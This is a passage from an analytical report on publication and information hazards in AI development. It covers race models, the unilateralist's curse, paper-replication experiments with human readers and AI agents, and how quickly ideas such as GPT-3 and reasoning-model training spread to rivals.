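By the same figures, secrecy can gain a leader only a limited amount of time. To gain the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example, a leader with the same chips as its rivals would need about five of these ideas that the rivals lacked. Rivals would find each idea within six months, so even a leader that made every such discovery in the field and hid them all would have only about two at a time that its rivals lacked. Its lead would be less than two and a half months.

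But the six-month figure may depend on openness, because rivals rediscover ideas quickly partly by reading the same papers. If every leading group stopped publishing, each might need much longer to find what the others knew, so withholding an idea would achieve more. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field covers this combined effect, which a calculation for a single paper misses.

### The unilateralist's curse

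Secrecy also fails if any one of the groups that hold an idea decides to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even when every group wants only to do good. Suppose that releasing an idea would do more harm than good, and that each of *N* groups has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group releases it is:

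1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 20 groups each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish a harmful result, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance is 23% with five groups and more than 99% with a hundred. Whether the result is published depends on the most optimistic group, and the others cannot retract it afterward.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups judge independently. If all 20 relied on the same evidence and always reached the same judgment, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 5%. AI laboratories hire from the same universities and read the same papers, so the true figure should lie between 5% and the figure for fully independent groups. Commercial motives raise the chance, since a company that gains customers or recruits by publishing is more likely to persuade itself that publication is safe.

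Groups can counter the curse by sharing their reasoning, although this may spread the dangerous idea. They can also vote. If the 20 groups released the idea only when a majority thought it safe, and their errors were again independent, the chance of a wrongful release would fall below one in a billion. A group that cannot consult the others can demand a wider margin of safety. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a group that shares the decision with three others should act only if it estimates that the benefit exceeds the harm by at least one standard deviation of the error in that estimate. Biologists took a collective approach in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA. They kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following year.

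Many people admire unilateral disclosures such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm over history, perhaps because people in the past were too deferential. But they argue that scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so deference does less to offset the curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, disagrees and notes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else. The formula cannot resolve this dispute because it assumes that release is harmful. When release is beneficial, the same arithmetic makes it likely that someone will publish despite the others' excessive caution.

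### When rivals know each other's strength

Unlike the calculations above, formal models of races account for how developers change their behaviour when they learn about one another. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous technology such as powerful AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a version as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

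Each state starts with a fixed capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so the state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. State *i* beats state *j* with probability:

e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, and 88% of the time if *m* is 20. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − *η*, where *η* stands for enmity.

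Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability, so each has an even chance of being behind and little reason to cut corners. In the second, each state knows only its own capability, and a weak state takes more risks because it expects to be behind. In the third, both capabilities are public. The states take fewer risks if the gap between them is wide, because the weaker one has little hope of catching up, but they cut corners to get ahead if the gap is narrow.

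In the model, ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on how decisive the race is, measured by *m*. In the main simulation, with high enmity, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues think races are less decisive in the early stages of a technology, when luck matters more, so disclosure should improve safety early on but may reduce it later. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about timing by a different argument.

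The paper illustrates the model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, and the United States believed it was behind and quickly built its own. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented some of this buildup. But Sputnik's launch publicly revealed a close Soviet rival in space and set off a race. The cases make the mechanism plausible but do not test it, because nobody can measure *m* for a real race.

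The information in this model is about how capable a rival is. A research paper often reveals this, but it also teaches a method that makes readers more capable, and the model can show why that may be dangerous. When races are extremely decisive, the leader's equilibrium safety is its lead divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. With *η* at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5 and therefore a 50% chance of disaster. If the leader publishes a method that narrows the lead to 0.35, the chance rises to 61%.

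The model also treats the race as a single decision, so the states cannot agree to slow down and then watch each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow two firms to adjust their pace over time while safety improves at a fixed rate. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product. Their *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that an argument for firms stopping before disaster depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops and trusting the other to be rational. Disclosure can therefore support an agreement to slow down, even if it would make a race more dangerous when there is no agreement.

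Some advocates of slower development want more disclosure. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that has proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, would also force laboratories to be more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *total research transparency would be nice*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that full transparency would make AI alignment rules much simpler to write and enforce. A problem for both proposals is that full transparency would also give away the methods for building AI.

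### How publishing everything could slow research

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan presents a model with a more surprising result, that sharing methods slows the whole race. The model has three laboratories in a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Faster research leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If they survive, a laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

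A racing laboratory stops speeding up when one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and *κ* is how much arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize. In Gan's main case the total is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Laboratories acting together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

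If every laboratory publishes every capability finding immediately, none can get ahead. Working faster no longer improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize, so the second term disappears. Each laboratory's research also moves all three forward together, so a laboratory can no longer speed up its own arrival while the others bear most of the added hazard, and *Nr* falls to *r*. The laboratories then choose the same pace as they would under a binding common rule.

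| Situation in Gan's main case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race with private findings | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Findings stay private, but the prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, or complete and immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is mostly an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set *κ* so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. A cut to 0.06% would almost halt research, and laboratories in the model accept this partly because income from serving customers doesn't count towards their goal.

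Gan also explains why real publication would fall short. A laboratory that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the race. Laboratories may also keep some research private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read the findings too. The result also requires all three laboratories to publish. A laboratory that published alone would give up its lead while the others kept theirs, and this is closer to the situation of most researchers deciding whether to post a paper.

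Openness may not speed up research overall, because developers may do less of it when they can keep less secret. Gan's laboratories do less when they can no longer profit from being first, which is an extreme version of Bostrom's point about investment. If publication gave every laboratory a 1.3-fold improvement in efficiency, each would have to cut its research compute by 23% (1 − 1/1.3) to cancel the gain in speed. A larger cut would make research slower than before.

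These models can't be used to determine how large the cut would be, because each assumes how developers respond to incentives instead of measuring it. They also don't establish how decisive the AI race is, how long rivals take to rediscover an idea, or how much safety research gains from each extra month. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying heavily on any single model. The acceleration calculation and Gan's result also assume that anyone who reads a method can use it immediately, which may be far from true of papers that omit implementation details.

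## Tests of how much a reader can rebuild from written sources

Researchers can test how much a body of writing reveals by giving it to capable people who know nothing else about the subject and seeing what they can build. An American weapons laboratory did this in the 1960s with the public literature on nuclear physics. Machine learning researchers have since run similar tests, first with human readers and more recently with AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through long tasks on their own.

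### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials wondered how easily another, the "Nth country", could build one. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California asked three physicists with recent doctorates to try designing a bomb using only unclassified sources. The physicists had little or no experience with nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The work lasted from May 1964 to April 1967.

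According to the National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified government records, the laboratory required the physicists to avoid classified material and to communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a weapons expert's facial expression might have revealed which ideas were promising. They could use the laboratory's computers and unclassified reports from its library.

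After about three person-years of work, they had a complete design. They didn't learn whether it would have worked until after their final briefing. One of them later recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them the explosion would have been of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

The physicists could have finished sooner, but they chose a harder design, partly because it interested them more. Two reviewers remarked that a government might prefer quick results. The physicists thought they had two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They knew a bomb was possible, and they could read the large literature on the relevant physics published since 1945.

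The experiment does not show that any reader could have done the same. When asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not. These three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the laboratory looked for people who had already shown they could do independent research. The three also reported possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, so they may have seen some facts the government meant to keep secret.

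The US Department of Energy still withholds the main conclusions, the bibliography and most of the design. The works in the bibliography were all unclassified, but releasing the list would create an attention hazard because a beginner could use it to find out what to read.

Nobody built the bomb, and a country trying to do so would also have needed fissile material, which the National Security Archive considers the most significant barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons. The laboratory's report put the cost of the necessary plants at about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Frank added that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on.

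A bomb design is useless to a country without fissile material. Chips are a similar barrier in AI, but several rival companies already own large numbers of them, so a written training method may be most of what such a company lacks.

### Raff's 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes the largest test with a human reader in machine learning. Raff tried on his own to write working programs from 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

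Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and checked which were associated with successful reproduction. Readability had the strongest association, and he reproduced every paper that he needed to read only once before implementing it. The association is partly circular, because he measured readability by the number of readings he needed. He also did better with papers that stated their settings and had more tables, and worse with papers that had many equations per page. Theoretical papers were harder to reproduce than experimental ones. A paper's age made no significant difference, and neither did whether its authors had released their code, which Raff did not use.

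Raff also sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. This suggests that the difficult papers often lacked something their authors could explain in an email. Raff mentions other possible reasons, including that a reply made him more motivated to continue. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers.

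He did not record why each attempt failed, but he remembered unclear notation, missing steps and apparently minor settings that made a big difference. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. One successful reproduction took him four and a half years, on and off, so a test with a deadline of a few days would have counted it as a failure.

The 63.5% figure comes from one experienced programmer working on papers that interested him. Some of the papers covered popular methods that lecture notes also explained. A beginner would probably have reproduced fewer papers, and a team of specialists more.

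### PaperBench

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents instead of human readers. It asked them to rebuild the experiments in 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The agents could search the internet but could not use the authors' code. Some clarifications from the authors gave them slightly more information than an ordinary reader would have. Each agent submitted a program, which the researchers ran on a fresh machine to separate real results from numbers that the agent had simply written into its files.

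The researchers and the papers' authors wrote a marking scheme, or *rubric*, for each paper. Each rubric is a tree that divides the paper into its main contributions, then into smaller parts, and finally into single requirements that a submission either meets or fails. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements. Some are met if the agent wrote the right code, others if the code ran, and others if the results matched the paper.

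Each branch has a weight for its importance, and its score is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper has two main contributions, weighted 3 and 1, and an agent scores 60% on the first and 20% on the second. Its score for the paper is (3 × 60% + 1 × 20%) / 4, or 50%. An agent can therefore earn a moderate score without reproducing any of the paper's main results.

In the main test, the best agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, or 24.4% with different instructions and a rule against stopping early. On a version that graded the code without running it, o1 scored 43.4%. The agents were much better at writing plausible code than at reproducing the paper's results with it.

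Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. Three people attempted each paper, and the researchers kept the best attempt. After 48 hours, with AI assistants allowed, these attempts met an average of 41.4% of the weighted requirements on three papers, compared with 26.6% for o1. The agent was ahead at first because it could write a lot of code in an hour, but it then made little progress, and the people overtook it after about a day. Three papers are too few for a precise comparison.

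### Newer tests

Those scores are out of date. In April 2026, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* reported an average of 33.7% on all 20 PaperBench papers with GLM-5, a Chinese model. The same model scored about 22.6% with simpler agent software, so about a third of the new score came from organising the agent's work better. Models stronger than GLM-5 have come out since.

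Progress has been faster where agents start with a paper's released code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes results on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents install and run that code. On the hardest tasks, the best agent of 2024 scored 21%. A model released in late 2025 reached 78%, and the test's maintainers now regard it as solved. The review warns that an older model's score is weak evidence of what a newer one can do.

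*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what each kind of release adds. The researchers sorted 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference, by what their authors had released. They chose one important result from each paper in advance, and an agent succeeded only if its own experiment came close enough to the published number.

| What the authors released, besides the paper | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
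|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| No code, but the data are public | 15% |

Released code and models clearly make results easier to reproduce, which supports treating them as a separate data hazard. The table may exaggerate the effect, because the three groups contain different papers, and those with nothing released may also cover work that is harder to reproduce. Salunkhe and colleagues also tested only four models, none of them among the strongest available.

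The agents often failed for reasons that had little to do with missing information. Their most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. On average, failed attempts used only 29% of the available computing time. A more persistent reader would do better, because they could check each attempt against the published number. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since one missing detail can make them all fail, but the success rate of single attempts still understates what a determined group could do.

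Results also depend heavily on who decides what counts as success. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, gave an agent four papers and a procedure for recording evidence for each claim. Over twelve runs, the agent matched all 158 of its recorded targets. But the agent divided the papers into targets differently from run to run, and it varied in what evidence it accepted. Matching these targets is weaker evidence than matching a result that someone else chose beforehand.

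Stronger models still leave most reproductions incomplete, at least outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) covers 93 experiments in fields such as chemistry, optics and robotics. The best agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had an average score of 59% but fully reproduced only 13 experiments. Seventy-one experiments were not fully reproduced by any agent. Agents often built and ran a reasonable simulation, then failed to show that its results supported the paper's claim. These experiments need specialised scientific software, so the figures are only a loose guide to how GPT-6 Astra would do on machine learning papers.

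Developers can also train agents to fill the gaps in a paper. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) hid the graphs in 100 well-known papers and asked agents to recreate them by experiment. They trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, to direct OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5, which did the programming. Faraday did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of tasks from a separate test set of papers. It was more likely to implement the method a paper described and to choose a smaller experiment that still tested the claim.

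Knowing which missing details are important looks like tacit knowledge that researchers acquire only through years of practice, yet Faraday improved at a similar skill through automated training. The evidence is weakened by the agents' internet access, the fame of the papers, and the use of the same kind of automated judge to both train and grade Faraday. However, human experts agreed with the judge on a sample of attempts that it had scored in Faraday's favour.

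### When the reader is an AI agent

Readers become better able to use a published paper as AI agents improve. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the people who can apply a piece of research but could not have produced it. Agents supply some of the skill needed to apply research, so this zone can expand to include a group with chips and money but few specialists. Someone who approved a paper in 2019 because only a few hundred people could use it may have been right at the time, but that reason may no longer hold, and no one can take the paper back.

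Agents also make it cheaper to try to reproduce many papers. In 2025, Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt with o1 cost about $400. In July and August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, invited volunteers to reproduce papers from that year's ICML with coding agents. According to Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every examined claim in 12% (266 papers). Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so the organisers still needed people to check the work.

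The volunteers could use whatever the authors had released, so these figures do not measure how much a reader could rebuild from the text alone. They do show how quickly agents can work through a conference's papers. Some publications have been fairly safe because nobody would pay an expert to test thousands of neglected ideas to find a few good ones, but that protection weakens as each test becomes cheaper.

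A company can refuse to help with a dangerous method, or close a user's account, only while the model runs on the company's servers. The most successful agent in Salunkhe and colleagues' test used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model that people can run on their own hardware.

Better agents could also make old papers less hazardous, because a paper saves a rival less time if the rival's agents can find the method without help. It is unclear how soon this will happen, because agents have had mixed results in tests of original research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test in which an agent worked on open problems for six days, after which experts rejected both of its papers. Reviewers judged another system's papers to be about as good as accepted conference papers, but the system's builders ran that evaluation themselves. For now, a paper probably saves an agent a lot of searching,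 especially if the paper's main idea is unusual.

### From small experiments to frontier training

All of the machine learning tests used little computing power compared with the training of a leading model. Agents in PaperBench had one modest graphics chip for up to 12 hours. Falck and colleagues allowed an hour on one-seventh of a more powerful chip, and told agents to scale down any experiment that would not fit. Hugging Face offered the first 750 volunteers $20 each in computing credit. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest experiment that still supported each paper's main claim, and excluded any that needed more than 96 hours on one H100 chip. Training Grok 4 would take about 350 million H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier, which is 3.6 million times that limit.

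Success at a small scale may not carry over to a larger one. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computer cluster, despite having access to one. He suspected that papers leave out details of how a cluster is organised or that the available software was inadequate, but he could not tell which. Large training runs also have problems that seldom show up in small ones, such as the hardware failures and sudden jumps in error that Meta's engineers recorded while training OPT-175B. A method that improves a small model may not help a large one, and a group can find out only by paying for a bigger experiment.

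OpenAI makes the same distinction in its July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6. In one test, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model on a single H100. It did much better than its predecessor, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not show it could design and run frontier training.

Meta roughly matched GPT-3 with OPT-175B by following OpenAI's published design. This is some evidence that a published description can be enough to rebuild a very large model, given about a thousand chips and experienced engineers. But Meta's engineers had to solve many problems that the description did not cover, and a group that relied on AI agents instead of experienced staff might not have solved them.

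The tests also make the reader's job easier by specifying which paper to work from. A company trying to build AGI has to decide which of thousands of methods to use and make them work together, and no paper describes a finished AGI that it could copy. Unlike the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, the company also doesn't know whether its goal is achievable.

A high score shows only that the document is sufficient for the task, not how much harm publishing it does. To learn how much the document speeds readers up, researchers would have to give it to one team, tell a second team only that the result exists, and compare how long each takes. Neither the laboratory nor the machine learning researchers included such a second team.

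## How long AI ideas have taken to spread

Past discoveries are a rough substitute for a controlled comparison, because researchers can often date when one group had an idea or capability and when others had it too. The time between those dates is the *diffusion lag*. A short lag may mean that rivals were about to find the idea anyway, in which case secrecy would have gained little time, or that the idea spread quickly because its discoverers published it.

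### Citation lags

In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) used the age of the papers that researchers cite to measure how quickly science spreads among American universities and companies across many fields. They mainly used the most common lag between a paper and the later papers that cite it. This lag averaged three years between universities and between universities and firms. Between firms, it was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Adams and colleagues suggest that scientific publishing, which rewards people for being first, spreads information faster than the patent system does, although they allow for other explanations.

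People learn of an idea well before they cite it in print, because they must first do their own research and publish it. Ideas also spread twice as fast in some industries as in others. They spread more slowly where publication took longer and faster where firms did a lot of research. AI ideas should spread faster than average on both counts, because preprints remove most of the wait for publication and a few very large companies do much of the research. The transformer had public code and a tutorial within a year of its publication.

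AI products now catch on faster than they did a few years ago. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them, counting a paper only if the research used the model, for example to classify documents. Models released in 2019 reached their peak use after 4.0 years, those from 2021 after 2.9 years, and those from 2023 after 1.5 years. Across individual models, the time to peak use was 27% shorter for each later year of release, and the period in which use stayed above half its peak was 23% shorter.

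The data end in 2025, and Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, which may exaggerate the trend. For example, the results cannot include a model released in 2023 whose use will peak in 2028. But the trend weakened only modestly when the analysis excluded the youngest models, so most of it is probably real. The trend is still weak evidence about how fast ideas spread, because a biologist can use a language model to sort documents without knowing how anyone trained it. Faster adoption by scientists therefore does not mean that rival developers learn new methods faster.

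Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, come closer to measuring ideas. They looked for phrases that pass from the abstract of one AI paper to the abstracts of papers that cite it. If 1,000 papers cite earlier work that uses a certain phrase, and 200 of them use it too, the phrase has a "sticking factor" of 20%. If only one in 1,000 of the other papers uses the phrase, its "sparking factor" is 0.1%. Dividing the sticking factor by the sparking factor gives 200, a sign that authors mostly pick the phrase up from the work they cite. The final score also depends on how common the phrase is.

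The ideas that spread most readily came in roughly equal shares from large technology companies, universities, and teams that included both, so a rule that restricted only the large companies' papers would have missed many of them. The method measures whether an idea carries over from one paper to the next, but not how long that takes. Case histories are more useful for the timing.

### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Two years later, Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, reconstructed how the ability to build such models had spread. Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models, and estimated when each was ready, what it cost and how many people built it. Many of the figures are informed guesses, because developers had published little of this information.

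DeepMind, a sister company of Google, had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but did not describe it publicly for another year. In 2021 the South Korean company Naver, the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and a partnership between Microsoft and Nvidia each announced a model larger than GPT-3. None of them let the public download the model. Meta was the first to succeed in deliberately replicating GPT-3, with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, had started earlier, but the largest model it trained had 20 billion parameters.

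DeepMind and Google needed much less time because they already had the chips, engineers and data. Cottier thinks they were held back by not realising how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow. For most other groups, the main barrier was the cost of compute, and the next was hiring people who had trained large models before. A typical project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. Cottier was 85% confident that only well-funded AI companies and their partners had built anything comparable in the two years after GPT-3.

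The cost of training a model like GPT-3 fell quickly. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million in total, including experiments. For a similar model, Meta spent about $1.7 million on the final run and $6 million in total. The uncertainty is large, but even the low end of the range for OpenAI's total, $15 million, is above the high end for Meta's, $10 million. Meta also had a smaller core team, with 11 people to OpenAI's 25. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Meta's engineers also had a published design to copy and better public software.

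Money could partly replace skill. Cottier estimated that a group with $2 million for compute would have needed the staff and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories, because its budget would have covered few mistakes. With $10 million, a team of about four would have been enough if its members had a combined two years of full-time experience training fairly large models. A document that helps a team avoid failed training runs therefore has much the same effect as a larger budget.

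Cottier did not count a lack of algorithmic insights among the main barriers. It was a minor barrier largely because the insights had been published. In March 2022, for example, DeepMind published evidence that most large models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. By Cottier's estimate, a developer who followed DeepMind's advice could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in the earlier calculation, that one paper provided about a year of ordinary progress.

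Datasets, smaller models, software and details of training methods also spread first and together made large models like GPT-3 easier to build, even though these releases did not look like instructions for doing so. Cottier calls this a *diffusion cascade*. For example, Meta trained OPT-175B partly on the Pile, a text collection released by EleutherAI, and split the model across chips with a method from Nvidia's public Megatron-LM code. A company that keeps its best model private can still help rivals build their own by releasing related tools.

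Cottier ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do first among the things that sped up other developers, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools. In Bostrom's terms, this publicity was largely an attention hazard. The transformer was already three years old, and in January 2020 OpenAI had published measurements of how steadily language models improve with size, data and compute. Because of GPT-3, other companies concluded that those measurements justified spending millions of dollars. The publicity was also an idea hazard, because few people had expected a model to learn new tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt.

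Cottier thinks that without the papers on GPT-3 and on these measurements, another group would have made one of the two discoveries about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. The earlier calculation assumed a six-month delay, in which case publishing one idea brought a still-distant AGI forward by about 10 days. A one-month delay reduces that to about two days, and an 18-month delay raises it to about a month. The estimate for GPT-3 is one person's judgment of what would have happened, so it doesn't show which of these figures is closest.

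Publication dates also understate the lag. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did. By that estimate, DeepMind had Gopher about 11 months after OpenAI could have published GPT-3.

### Reasoning models

The next major advance spread much faster. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The announcement included graphs of accuracy rising with more of this training and with more time to think, along with several complete examples of the model's reasoning.

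OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, the practice problems or its method for scoring attempts. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. Other developers knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it used, but had to work out the details themselves.

| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview | What outsiders gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | Preview of DeepSeek's R1-Lite | 69 | Evidence that a second company could do it |
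| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 | A downloadable model, with little about its training |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 | Full reasoning that other developers could copy |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | A downloadable model and a paper on the method |
| 24 January 2025 | TinyZero, from researchers at Berkeley | 134 | Code for a very small version |
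| 18 March 2025 | DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University | 187 | Code, data and many missing training details |

DeepSeek's method turned out to be simple. The model writes a group of answers to a question that has a checkable solution, such as a mathematics problem. A program gives each answer a reward, *r*, of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers for following a set format.) Each answer then receives an *advantage*:

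advantage = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek first applied this training directly to its V3 model, with no examples of good reasoning to imitate. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to write longer solutions and check its own work. The finished R1, which did learn from some examples, scored 79.8%, about the same as o1.

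DeepSeek had already published this algorithm in February 2024, before o1 appeared. But until it saw o1, it probably had no reason to expect so much from running the algorithm for longer on a larger model. Some of the public literature was less helpful. OpenAI had published influential research in 2023 on scoring each step of a solution, and many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on step-by-step scores or on searching through a tree of possible solutions. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither had worked well. Its paper therefore gave readers a method and saved them from repeating those experiments.

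Moonshot AI described a similar method in the same week, also without step-by-step scores or tree search. That two companies reached much the same method within about four months of OpenAI announcing o1 is good evidence that capable developers needed little more than the announcement. The rediscovery was not clearly independent, since both companies had seen o1 and their researchers may have exchanged ideas informally.

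DeepSeek's paper also left gaps, because the company did not release its training code or data. Within four days, the Berkeley group had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned to solve a number puzzle, for less than $30 of compute. Reproducing it in larger models was harder. When the researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua first applied the published algorithm to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the model scored 30% on the mathematics competition, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported from the same starting model.

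They reached 50% after making several changes, with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. One change was to skip questions where the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect. In both cases every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This follows easily from the formula, but DeepSeek's paper didn't mention it. Outsiders filled in such details in less than two months and published the results.

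Outsiders waited 23 months for a replication of GPT-3 but only 130 days for a downloadable model comparable to o1. Cost explains much of the difference. A group that wanted its own GPT-3 had to pay for a new training run, whereas DeepSeek added reasoning to V3, a model it had already trained. It later put the cost of that extra training at about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of what it reported for V3. Developers who already have a model can adopt an idea that improves it as soon as they understand the idea.

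### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Analysts now track a broader lag, the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. For the newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (published on 3 December), Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

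How far behind open-weight models are depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. Estimates made on release days are therefore lower than the average over time. On their release days, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, counting from the release of o1-preview.

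Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the gap over every day in a period. The average gap was four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. But Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. For example, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, with an uncertainty range of roughly 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The scores are close enough that Kimi K2.6 may have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro, and perhaps as good as some later models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average gap rose to six months.

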